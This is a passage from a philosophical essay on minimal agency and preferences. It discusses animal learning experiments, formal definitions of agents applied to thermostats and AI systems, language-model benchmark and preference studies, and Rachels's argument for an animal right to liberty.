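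Suppose the cup starts at a distance *d* and the chick walks a distance *x* towards it. For the first set of chicks, the gap becomes *d* + *x*, so walking towards the food widens the gap, and they can reach the food only by walking *d* in the opposite direction. For the second set, the gap becomes *d* − *x*/2, so they only have to walk further than usual. Hershberger took his title from Lewis Carroll's Alice, who has to walk away from things to reach them.

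In half of each set, the cup moved alone, and in the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup in each trial. It then had ten trials with the motor off.

| What moved | Distance compared with the chick | Trials in which chicks reached the food | With the motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | twice as far | 22% | 97% |
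| Everything visible | half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup alone | twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup alone | half as far | 99% | 100% |

The last column shows that the failing chicks could walk well enough and still wanted to eat. The cup's movement alone did not confuse them either, because the chicks whose cup moved half as far did very well. The rest mostly kept chasing their food up the alley for a hundred trials.

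Heyes and Dickinson concluded from this that a chick's approach to food, however purposeful it looks, does not depend on a belief about what approaching will achieve. On their account, the chick runs towards the cup because it associates the sight of the cup with food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that approaching the cup may have led to food often enough, in about 30 per cent of trials, to sustain a false belief about what approaching achieves.

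Heyes and Dickinson answered with an experiment on a pigeon that pecked at a small light because the light had regularly signalled food. They then arranged for pecking to cancel the food, and the pigeon gradually stopped. The light now signalled food again, so the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had learned that it got food by not pecking, it would have continued to hold off.

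That is a strong argument about the pigeon, but the chicks' results were more mixed than the averages suggest. With the cup moving alone, all but one of the chicks that had to walk away at some point reached the food four times in a row from the furthest starting place. They had learned to head for a piece of glitter tape on the wall that marked the right spot, but then they got worse. Hershberger thought they had begun to turn towards the cup too early, and once they turned, they chased it. Some walked away from the cup, pecking at the wall, then spun round and lunged at the cup.

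One bird, Chick No. 3, did better in the harder condition, where everything moved. It stood tall, faced the side wall, and sidestepped until the tape was straight in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It reached the food in 54 of its last 60 trials. If it put its head down too soon, it chased the cup like the others, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. Hershberger said that this chick had reorganised its task and not itself, meaning that it had never learned to approach in reverse. Rachels would have had no reason to object, because the chick had replaced a method that failed with one that worked, whether it understood the alley or had stumbled on the right steps.

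The other chicks' failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have known what to do without being able to do it. Someone learning to reverse a trailer may know which way to turn the wheel for some time before she can do it reliably. The chicks were very young and had little practice walking, so they may have had a similar difficulty. Their failure also doesn't settle whether they had preference autonomy, since Regan allowed the belief to be wrong. A chick might want the food and falsely believe that running at it will help. But if a hundred trials cannot change this belief, attributing it to the chick adds very little to the observation that chicks run at food.

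### Toddlers and cartoons

Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) adapted the devaluation test for children aged 18 months to four years. The children touched one of two icons on a screen to see a clip from one cartoon, and the other to see a clip from a different cartoon. The experimenters then showed them one cartoon repeatedly until it was boring. In the final test, neither icon played a clip. Children aged two and over mostly touched the icon for the other cartoon. The youngest children touched both icons about equally, although they too preferred the cartoon they had seen less when the icons worked.

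Kenward and colleagues (2009) got a similar result by making an object more attractive instead of less. Two-year-olds became more likely to press a button that had fetched it for them, but infants of 14 and 19 months did not. The younger infants may not have learned exactly what the button did, may not have come to want the object, or may have had both the belief and the desire without combining them.

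There is good reason to doubt that passing this test is necessary for agency. If it were, most children would become agents at around their second birthday. Few parents would believe that the girl who pushed a chair across the kitchen for a biscuit is just old enough to be an agent, while her eighteen-month-old brother, who crawls to the cat's bowl, is too young.

In a later experiment, the same Cambridge group showed 42 three- and four-year-olds about twenty cartoon clips each. Half of the children always saw both icons during training, while the others saw one at a time. After the experimenters made one cartoon boring, the children trained with both icons touched its icon less. The children trained with one icon at a time touched both at the same rates relative to their training. They were no younger and had watched about as many clips, so the difference came from how they had learned.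 If a normal three-year-old can fail this test after six minutes of the wrong kind of practice, an eighteen-month-old's failure can't show that she never acts for a goal. For the same reason, researchers should try several kinds of training before concluding that an animal never does.

### Chimpanzees and better evidence

The lever tests concern beliefs about what an action produces. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs about where something is, using chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. A chimpanzee got a clue about which of two boxes held food and chose a box. It then got a clue that favoured the other box and could choose again.

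Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces the details of the experiments. In one, the weak clue was a rattle from a shaken box, and the strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane. In the next, the weak clue was a trace of food behind a box, and the strong clue was a rattle, this time made by peanuts in a plastic capsule. The weak clue came first in half of the tests and the strong clue came first in the other half. On some other trials the first choice was final, so the chimpanzees had a reason to take it seriously.

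The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports that the fifteen chimpanzees in these two experiments were significantly more likely to switch boxes when their first clue had been the weak one. A later clue often failed to move them, so they were not just following the latest one. A rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger in the other, so they can't have been following a simple rule such as trusting their eyes over their ears. They might still have learned how reliable each clue was and chosen the box with the best one, but that is a fairly good description of weighing evidence.

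A further experiment tested whether 22 chimpanzees would revise a belief when new information undermined the evidence for it. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, then saw the experimenter take out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the other, it chose a box after seeing what looked like food through a blurry glass screen, then found that the screen either had a picture of an apple stuck to it or was clear. In both versions, the chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the new information gave another explanation for the original clue.

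Philosophers call such information an undermining defeater. Unlike ordinary contrary evidence, it discredits a reason for believing something without directly supporting the opposite. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) argue that to respond to an undermining defeater, an individual must treat its own evidence as evidence and judge that it may be misleading, which they call a basic form of reflection. Jan Engelmann, a researcher on the chimpanzee study, told Scientific American that the results are very hard to explain without some notion of reflection (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*).

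I think the stone shows slightly less than this. If the chimpanzees had learned to expect one thing in each box, a stone was direct evidence that the box held no apple, and they could have changed their minds without thinking about their reasons. But the leaf had much less effect, so they must have connected the stone with a noise they had heard earlier. This is a problem for Davidson, who thought that no creature without language could recognise that it had been wrong. It is much less of a problem for Korsgaard, because a chimpanzee that doubts whether the apple is there has not asked whether it ought to want it.

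Other species have done worse with unreliable evidence, though on a different task. Blakey and colleagues tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person's actions always showed where a reward was, and another person's did so only half the time. The children and animals followed both people about equally, although they became less willing to follow either as the trials went on. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that adults did discriminate, depending on how strong the counterevidence was. The dogs' failure doesn't count against their having beliefs, because a dog can be wrong about a gap in the hedge and correct itself without remembering who has misled it.

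### Crickets and bumblebees

Insects can pass a version of the devaluation test. Mizunami and colleagues (2019) taught crickets that a particular smell went with water. After moderate training, crickets that had drunk their fill stopped approaching the smell. After extended training, they failed the test and approached it anyway. The experiment shows that the value of an outcome can affect a cricket's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a cricket knows what its own actions achieve, because the crickets had learned a connection between a smell and water, not between an action and its result.

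Loukola and colleagues (2017) came nearer to this with bumblebees, which had to roll a small ball to a marked spot for sugar solution. Some bees watched another bee roll the furthest of three balls, the only one not glued down. When these bees were tested with all three balls loose, they usually rolled the nearest one, even if it was a different colour. A bee that only copied what it saw would have rolled the furthest. The bees seem to have pursued the same result by an easier method, which is part of what Rachels had in mind, and this is more impressive than anything Darwin's worms did with paper triangles. But nobody had made the sugar less attractive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bees would have left the ball alone if they had stopped wanting the sugar.

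### What an association can explain

Dickinson explained even goal-directed pressing by an association between the press and the food, whereas a habit depends on an association between the situation and the press. Showing that an animal doesn't act from habit is therefore not enough to show that it has beliefs. Someone could accept all of the rat experiments and say that thinking of the press makes the rat think of the food, and that if the food has been spoiled, this thought discourages it from pressing.

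Contingency degradation doesn't rule this out. In many theories of association, signals compete. When free pellets start to arrive, the box comes to signal food, and the press becomes a weaker signal. The rat would then press less often without any idea that one thing causes another. *What can associative learning do for planning?* makes a similar case about more impressive behaviour. Its simulations, in which a model learns the value of each action from experience, reproduced the main patterns in experiments on planning in orangutans, bonobos and ravens.

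Regan did not need to deny any of this. In a moderately trained rat, the association that Dickinson describes plays the role that Regan's definition gives to a belief, and as with Frey's objection, it matters little what we call it. What a person has when she reaches for a light switch may well be just as simple. The preference is the harder part of Regan's definition, because a small computer program that stored the result of each action and a number for its value would pass both lever tests, and nobody would think that it liked pellets.

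Rachels needed more than the lever tests provide, because those tests never require a new strategy. An experimenter could jam the lever, leave the rat some unfamiliar way of getting the food, and wait for the rat to find it. She could then spoil the food for the rat in another place and see whether the rat abandoned its new method. This would test the rat's inventiveness and the desire behind it in the same animal, which neither Hershberger's alley nor Adams and Dickinson's lever could do alone.

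## Formal tests and artificial systems

Psychologists test whether a rat presses a lever less after they change what the lever does. Computer scientists have turned the idea behind this test into a general definition of an agent, which they can apply to a machine without first deciding whether it has beliefs or desires.

### Adapting to what one's actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy, the rule that gives its action in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock of the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

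Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intends 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

P(cheese | heads right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | heads left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

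A mouse that wants cheese should head right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap and the mouse should head left. They also swap if she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The mouse then has to head away from the cheese to reach it. Most of Hershberger's chicks failed to learn a very similar task.

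The mouse needs a chance to discover the change, so the change has to last for many trials, and we look at what the mouse does once its behavior has settled. Testing people is easier because we can tell them about the change. The man who keeps opening the wrong cupboard might never learn from repeated trials, but he would probably go to the right one if his daughter told him where the tea was just before he got up.

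The same method can distinguish a system's goals from its means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese arrive equally often wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. If it keeps adjusting, it presumably wants to be in a particular square. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments correctly identify decisions and the goals behind them. One assumption is that every agent always chooses the best available policy, which real mice don't do.

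### Goals or reactions?

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, took a different route, which starts from Dennett's idea that an agent is whatever we predict best by crediting it with goals. They compared two ways of explaining a record of behaviour. A device explanation lists a response to each situation. An agent explanation supposes a goal and predicts whatever would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer begins by treating the two as equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule:

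P(agent | record) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the record if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and D is the record's probability if the system is a device, averaged over possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a maze with four coloured balloons, each of which might be its goal. The devices they considered could react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move.

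| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey supports the agent explanation more strongly than the perfect journey does, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple list of reactions would hardly ever get there. In another trial, the triangle turned back on its way to one balloon and went to another. The device explanation fitted this better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation fitted much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their minds occasionally. The triangle's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the verdict depends partly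 on what the observer is willing to count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their definition as relative.

### The thermostat with its heater reversed

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 19 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Their formulas for the maze give the same answer in a small example. Suppose we check the thermostat ten times in bitter weather, and each time the room is below 19 degrees and the heater is on. We don't know in advance how often such a device switches on in the cold. If we treat every rate from never to always as equally likely, the probability of ten out of ten is 1/11. We also don't know how often an agent that wants 19 degrees makes the best choice, and the same assumption again gives 1/11. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is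 therefore exactly one half.

Somebody then reverses the heater so that it cools the room. We check ten more times, and the thermostat still switches it on every time. The device explanation fits all twenty readings, so D is 1/21. On the agent explanation, the thermostat has made the best choice ten times and the worst choice ten times. There are 184,756 ways to arrange ten mistakes among twenty choices, so G is 1/21 divided by 184,756, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent falls to about 0.000005.

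The agent explanation still fails if we suppose that the thermostat now wants the room to be cold. If we used a stove to warm the room to 21 degrees, the thermostat would switch the heater off, although leaving it on would cool the room.

Kenton and colleagues themselves use the reversed heater as an example. Suppose the room is at 17 degrees half the time and at 21 degrees the other half, running the heater changes the temperature by one degree in ten minutes, and nothing else affects it. The table gives the average distance from 19 degrees after ten minutes.

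| Heater | Rule: on when cold | Rule: on when warm |
|---|---|---|
| Warms the room | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cools the room | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A system that was trying to keep the room near 19 degrees would change its rule if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat would keep following its old rule, so it isn't an agent on this definition. However, its designer would have wired it the other way round if she had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore hold that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

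Counting the designer also reverses the other calculation. Suppose she swaps the wires as soon as somebody reverses the heater. The record now has the heater on for ten cold readings and off for the next ten. All twenty settings were the best choice, so G is 1/21. A device that reacts only to cold would rarely produce this record, so D is 1/21 divided by 184,756.

| What we count | Would the rule change? | P(agent) after twenty readings |
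|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | no | 0.000005 |
| Thermostat and designer | yes | 0.999995 |

Kenton and colleagues think that we should often count the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is good advice for an engineer who wants to know what training has shaped a system to do, but poor advice for anyone who wants to know whether a thermostat itself acts. If pumping blood had done our ancestors no good, natural selection would have produced a different organ, so a heart together with its evolutionary history would seem to pass the same test. In these cases the designer or the lineage adapts, not the thermostat or the heart.

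*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), another formal proposal, does not consider a system's history. It counts a machine as an agent if we can consistently interpret its inner states as beliefs that it uses to solve a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. This avoids crediting the thermostat with its designer's flexibility, but even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation under which it influences the world.

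The two definitions differ on systems that have stopped learning. Engineers often train a program by reward and then fix its policy. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is an agent but that the fixed policy generally is not, since it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. For Orseau and colleagues, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a strong candidate for a goal-based explanation even though it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its millions of internal settings.

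Kenton and colleagues object that this approach looks only at what a system does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. It is also uninformative when there is only one yes-or-no choice to explain. In the thermostat example, a single reading gives G and D the same value, one half. These are good objections, but their own definition is hard to apply to language models. A model's internal settings stay the same while people use it, yet what it does late in a task depends heavily on what happened earlier. The model adapts much as the mouse does if we count the notes it carries from one attempt to the next as learning, but it never adapts if we count everything it would ever do, given any notes, as one fixed policy.

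### Butlin on learning for later

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, started from Dretske's condition that an agent must have learned its responses, and found it too lenient. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training program supplied the right label and adjusted AlexNet to make that label more likely. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's condition, but it doesn't pursue anything, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

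Butlin contrasted it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games about as well as people do. DQN was never told the right move (it received only the score), and each move affected what it saw next. It had to learn that a move which scores nothing may lead to a place where it can score. To do this, it adds a term for the future to the running average that explains habits in rats:

new value = old value + a × (reward + γ × value of the best next move − old value)

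Here γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. Suppose that *a* is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every value starts at zero. Opening a door scores nothing, but a move in the room behind it scores 10. After one visit, the scoring move has a value of 0.5 × 10, or 5. The next time DQN opens the door, the value of opening it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, even though that action scores no points itself.

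Butlin concluded that agency requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value (what an output makes possible later). This requirement is a fairly good machine counterpart of Regan's phrase "with a view to". It excludes AlexNet and the thermostat, and it also excludes a program that only calculates a route on a map its programmer supplied, because that program learns nothing.

On this view, a system is still an agent after its engineers have stopped its learning, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history. Butlin's verdict here is better than that of Kenton and colleagues, because a woman who suddenly lost the ability to learn anything new would still be acting when she put the kettle on. But his emphasis on history also leads him to deny agency to things that behave just as agents do. Engineers could train a second program to copy DQN move for move by giving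 it the right answers, as they did with AlexNet, and Butlin holds that this program would not be an agent. He says the same of an exact replica of a human adult that formed by chance, at least at first. Many people would find that hard to accept if they saw the replica go to the window and open it.

Butlin denied in 2022 that basic language models are agents. They learn to predict the next word of a text somebody else has written, so their outputs during training do not affect what comes next. He noted that developers sometimes train such models further by reward. Developers now do this on long tasks in which each command a model gives changes what it sees, and the resulting models seem to meet his condition for agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, went further and argued that programs that search ahead using a model of their surroundings can reasonably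 be said to act for reasons.

### Dung on degrees of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks it is unhelpful to ask only whether a machine is an agent. He scores systems separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A person with locked-in syndrome scores very highly on every dimension except efficacy, because she can do almost nothing without help. A program that plays a video game starts its own moves but affects only a virtual world. One system is more of an agent than another overall only if it scores higher on at least one dimension and lower on none.

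Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for the rest, and says we can equally well describe it as having preferences. But he means much less by "preference" than Regan did, and doesn't require that anything please the system. For Dung, a system has a preference if assuming that it seeks some state helps us predict what it does, so bacteria and chess programs qualify but pocket calculators don't.

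He also holds that ChatGPT lacked even minimal autonomy when he wrote, because it did nothing until somebody typed a prompt. This criterion depends too much on how people happen to run the system. A dog that sleeps until its owner rattles the lead is no less autonomous than one that wakes by itself, and a programmer can make a chatbot active without a user by automatically sending it a blank message every minute. Regan's word "initiate" is better understood as a requirement about why the system does what it does once something has set it off.

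### Recent minimum conditions

Researchers who build or regulate AI agents have proposed several lower limits since 2025.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires an agent to have lasting effects on an environment, pursue goals over several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. A basic chatbot does not meet these requirements. The goals may come from outside the system, and Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight, so the proposal addresses what engineers should call an agent, not whether anything acts in Regan's sense.

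Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues. Their "functional agency" requires actions directed at an objective, some representation of the outcomes of those actions, and adaptation when those outcomes change. A thermostat meets only the first of these conditions. They say that this is autonomy about means, and that choosing one's own ends is a stronger condition. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the representation of outcomes the essential property of agency, so an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted otherwise.

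Foster's distinction in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) comes closest to Rachels's word "devise": "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A spacecraft that follows a mission plan with stored fallback branches is still executing a policy, like the garden machine with its list of exits. An AI agent that receives a goal in ordinary language may generate a plan that nobody had written before. These newer systems differ from older learning programs in that nobody has to tell them how each particular task works. Foster grants that novelty alone is not the difference, since the older programs also surprised their designers.

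All these conditions concern what a system can do. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) distrust behaviour as evidence of agency and instead examine how a system processes information. They distinguish systems that pass on their input unchanged, systems that transform it by fixed rules, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity. They argue that only systems of the third kind can be agents, though not all of them are. They list on-off thermostats in the first class and, under another name, in the second, but thermostats don't qualify as agents in either class.

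Such an internal condition would rule out the mechanical dog with its look-up table, which no test of behaviour could do. But it has the same problem with language models as the definition in *Discovering Agents*. Whether a model's rules change during a task depends on whether its notes are part of its rules or part of its input, and inspecting the machine more closely will not settle that.

### Games without instructions

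The best current evidence about adaptation comes from a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has at most five keys, an undo button, and the ability to select a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine several things the player has had to work out. The designers kept out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and ran up to a million random moves to check that nobody could pass any level by luck except the easy opening ones.

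Players are scored on how few actions they take compared with people who are also new to the game. A system that blindly tries everything therefore scores badly even if it wins. Between them, the human testers could solve every environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent at launch.

That gap closed within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the July results, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those from early September. For November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2.

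| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best available | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In July, the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. A person who forgot why she had made each move would also do badly, and we would not conclude that she couldn't reason. By September, the standard setup let a model keep notes of its choice, and the other setup also preserved its reasoning. With that help, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan, which is close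 to what *Agency as a functional kind* requires.

The builder of the garden machine could always raise its score by adding moves to its list, and the Foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests. The Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles although nobody had told it the code or which test it was taking. For the new test, the designers made each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games, and they keep the games for official scoring private. AI companies may still have trained their models on thousands of invented games. But if that training makes a model good at games it has never seen, the model has learned how to work out new games, much as a dog that has lived in many gardens gets better at escaping the next one.

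We can no longer reasonably deny that these models find new ways to reach a goal when circumstances change. We learn much less from the test about whether they want anything. Its designers list goal-setting among the abilities it measures, because the player has to discover what counts as winning. But a model can work out that it must move a block onto a square without caring whether the block gets there.

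### Do language models have preferences?

Researchers have looked for preferences in language models by offering them choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, repeating each question with the order reversed. They then looked for a single scale of values that would account for all the answers. On their model, each outcome *x* has an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

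P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* is worth 1, *y* is worth 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better than smaller models' did, and were less likely to show cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the probability-weighted average of its outcomes.

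This is more order than one would expect from a system that only echoed what it had last read. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the values models appear to have can change a great deal with small changes in the question's format. Someone who has to choose between two outcomes will choose one even if she doesn't care which, and a slight habit of answering one way can then look like a preference.

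A model also gives up nothing by answering a question. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) therefore told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but added that the best-scoring option would cause them pain of a stated intensity. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. But the models were only told about the pain, whereas the rats in a devaluation experiment had actually been ill. The models had also learned from a vast amount of human writing in which people avoid pain.

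Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said with what they did. They asked models which topics they liked, let them move around a virtual environment where different places offered different topics, and attached costs and rewards to some of the choices. The models' stated preferences often predicted where they went, more reliably in some models than in others. But when the researchers reworded a well-being questionnaire without changing its meaning, the models' answers were inconsistent. Tagliabue and Dung were uncertain whether they had measured welfare at all.

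The agreement between words and choices is the most interesting of these results, because a habit of answering questionnaires would not obviously carry over to how a model moves around. It is still weak evidence of preferences in Regan's sense. The same training shapes what a model says and what it does, so the two could agree without anything being better or worse for the model. A more telling experiment would change what a topic leads to, without mentioning the change in the prompt, and test whether the model stopped giving something up to reach that topic.

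### Whose goals are they?

Suppose a traveller asks a language model to buy her the cheapest ticket to Leeds. The booking site crashes, and the model finds another way to buy the ticket. This fits Rachels's sequence exactly, except that it is disputable whether the model wants anything. Someone who thinks the lower standards now admit machines can say that the model wants to buy the ticket in Dung's minimal sense, and that Rachels never explained what more wanting involves. An opponent will reply that the traveller is the one who wants the ticket, and that the model is her instrument, like a car's route planner.

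Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. If the trouble is only that somebody else supplied the objective, the argument would also exclude clear cases of agency. A sheepdog wants to round up sheep because farmers bred its ancestors to want it, but the desire is still the dog's own. A cook who makes an omelette because a customer ordered one is also acting, though she might never have thought of making it herself.

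Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, agrees that the origin of a goal does not matter. He calls an agent delegated if somebody holds a mandate (a revocable authorisation) over it, and autonomous if nobody does. A program that plays games against itself is therefore autonomous, even though its designers chose its goal. This distinction is useful for deciding who should answer for what a system does. But revoking a mandate need not change how the system works, so the distinction doesn't establish whether the system had a goal of its own.

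The cook has her own reasons for taking on the customer's goal. She wants her wages, or takes pride in her omelettes, and that would still be true if the customer changed his mind. We can ask whether the model also has a goal that remains once the traveller's request is gone. If the traveller's next message is about a recipe, the model stops looking for trains, so that goal seems to have been the traveller's.

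Some of a model's tendencies survive a change of prompt. For example, it may refuse to help with a fraud however the user words the request. That tendency can't be the user's goal, because it frustrates the user. It might belong to the company that trained the model, but training alone doesn't settle this, since parents train their children to be honest and an adult's honesty is still her own. On Wilcox's account, an animal comes to own its desires only if it can spit out the fruit or walk away. A model that learns by reward does learn from its own attempts, but it can't refuse the next adjustment, so on his account its tendencies would be more like those of the monkey that could not escape the shocks.

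The case for machine agency is therefore much stronger on Rachels's standard than on Regan's. Anyone who understands wanting as Dung does should accept that some language models now meet Rachels's standard, at least during a task, regardless of who first supplied the goal. Regan's standard requires that the individual be pleased or frustrated by what happens. Neither a perfect score in an unfamiliar game nor a consistent set of choices shows that a model has such reactions.

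## Consciousness, liberty and the moral weight of minimal agency

A dog that wants to get into the lane and goes through the hedge when the gate is shut meets both Regan's standard of agency and Rachels's. That alone doesn't show that anyone ought to leave the gate open. Rachels had tried to supply the missing argument in *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?* (1976), fourteen years before he set out his standard of rationality.

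### Looking for a relevant difference

Rachels started from a right that we are confident humans have, and asked whether any difference between humans and animals would justify denying it to animals. He did not count species itself as such a difference, just as race does not justify treating people differently. A man can learn mathematics and a rabbit can't, but the man has an interest in not being tortured because he can feel pain, and so can the rabbit. The same reasoning does not extend freedom of worship to rabbits, since a rabbit has no religion to practise. The answer may therefore vary by right and by species.

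Rachels needed a definition of liberty that did not exclude animals from the start. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had defined freedom as the ability of a "rational agent" to act as seems best to him without external constraints. But a lion in a zoo is less free than a lion in the wild, whether or not it ever considers what is best. Rachels replaced the rational agent with "a being" who is able "to do as he pleases". Anything with preference autonomy can be free or unfree in this sense.

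Rachels then considered why people have a right to liberty. One possibility is that liberty is good in itself, in which case it is presumably good for any animal that can want to do one thing rather than another. Another is that confinement damages people's other interests. It damages animals' interests too, and Rachels cited a pathologist who found sharply increased rates of heart disease, cancer and ulcers among animals in a Philadelphia zoo. On this second view, how much liberty an animal needs depends on what confinement does to it. Rachels thought that lions might need their natural habitat, that hens could do well with a large area to roam, and that most insects might have no interest in freedom. On this view, an insect could be an agent without a claim to liberty.

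### The monkeys that went hungry

A follower of Kant could object that liberty matters more for people, because they need it to act on their sense of right and wrong. Rachels replied that some animals have moral virtues too. In his view, an individual is compassionate if it wants others not to suffer and acts on that desire, whether or not it thinks compassion is good. Compassion of this kind requires only preference autonomy and a preference about somebody else.

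His evidence came from experiments that Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris published in 1964. A rhesus monkey learned to get food by pulling either of two chains, each of which worked only when its own light was on. The experimenters put a second monkey behind a one-way mirror, where the first could see it. After three days they wired only one of the chains so that pulling it brought food but also gave the second monkey a severe electric shock.

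Most of the monkeys consistently went hungry rather than shock another monkey. Rachels reports that 6 of 8 did so in one series, 6 of 10 in a second and 13 of 15 in a third. One monkey pulled neither chain for twelve days, and another did the same for five.

The experimenters checked several other explanations. Sex made no difference. Dominance, which they had determined by making pairs compete for 100 grapes, made no difference either, so the monkeys were probably not just afraid of a powerful neighbour. Monkeys were more reluctant to give shocks if they had received shocks themselves or had shared a cage with the victim.

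These results are good evidence that another monkey's distress affected the monkeys at the chains, but weaker evidence that those monkeys wanted the other one not to suffer. A monkey might have left the chain alone to spare itself a horrible sight. Having felt the shocks could make the sight more frightening, and a cage-mate's distress might be harder to watch than a stranger's, so both of those findings fit either explanation. Rachels mentions the twelve-day fast as an extreme case of sacrifice, but one of the chains hurt nobody, so compassion gave the monkey no reason to refuse it. Fear of the whole apparatus, or confusion about which chain did the harm, would explain the fast at least as well.

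An experimenter could test this by letting the monkey pull a screen across the mirror. If it only wanted to avoid the sight, it would close the screen and go on eating. If it wanted the other monkey not to suffer, and remembered what the chain did, the screen should make little difference. Rachels might fairly answer that people's compassion is often mixed with a wish to stop feeling upset, and we still call it compassion.

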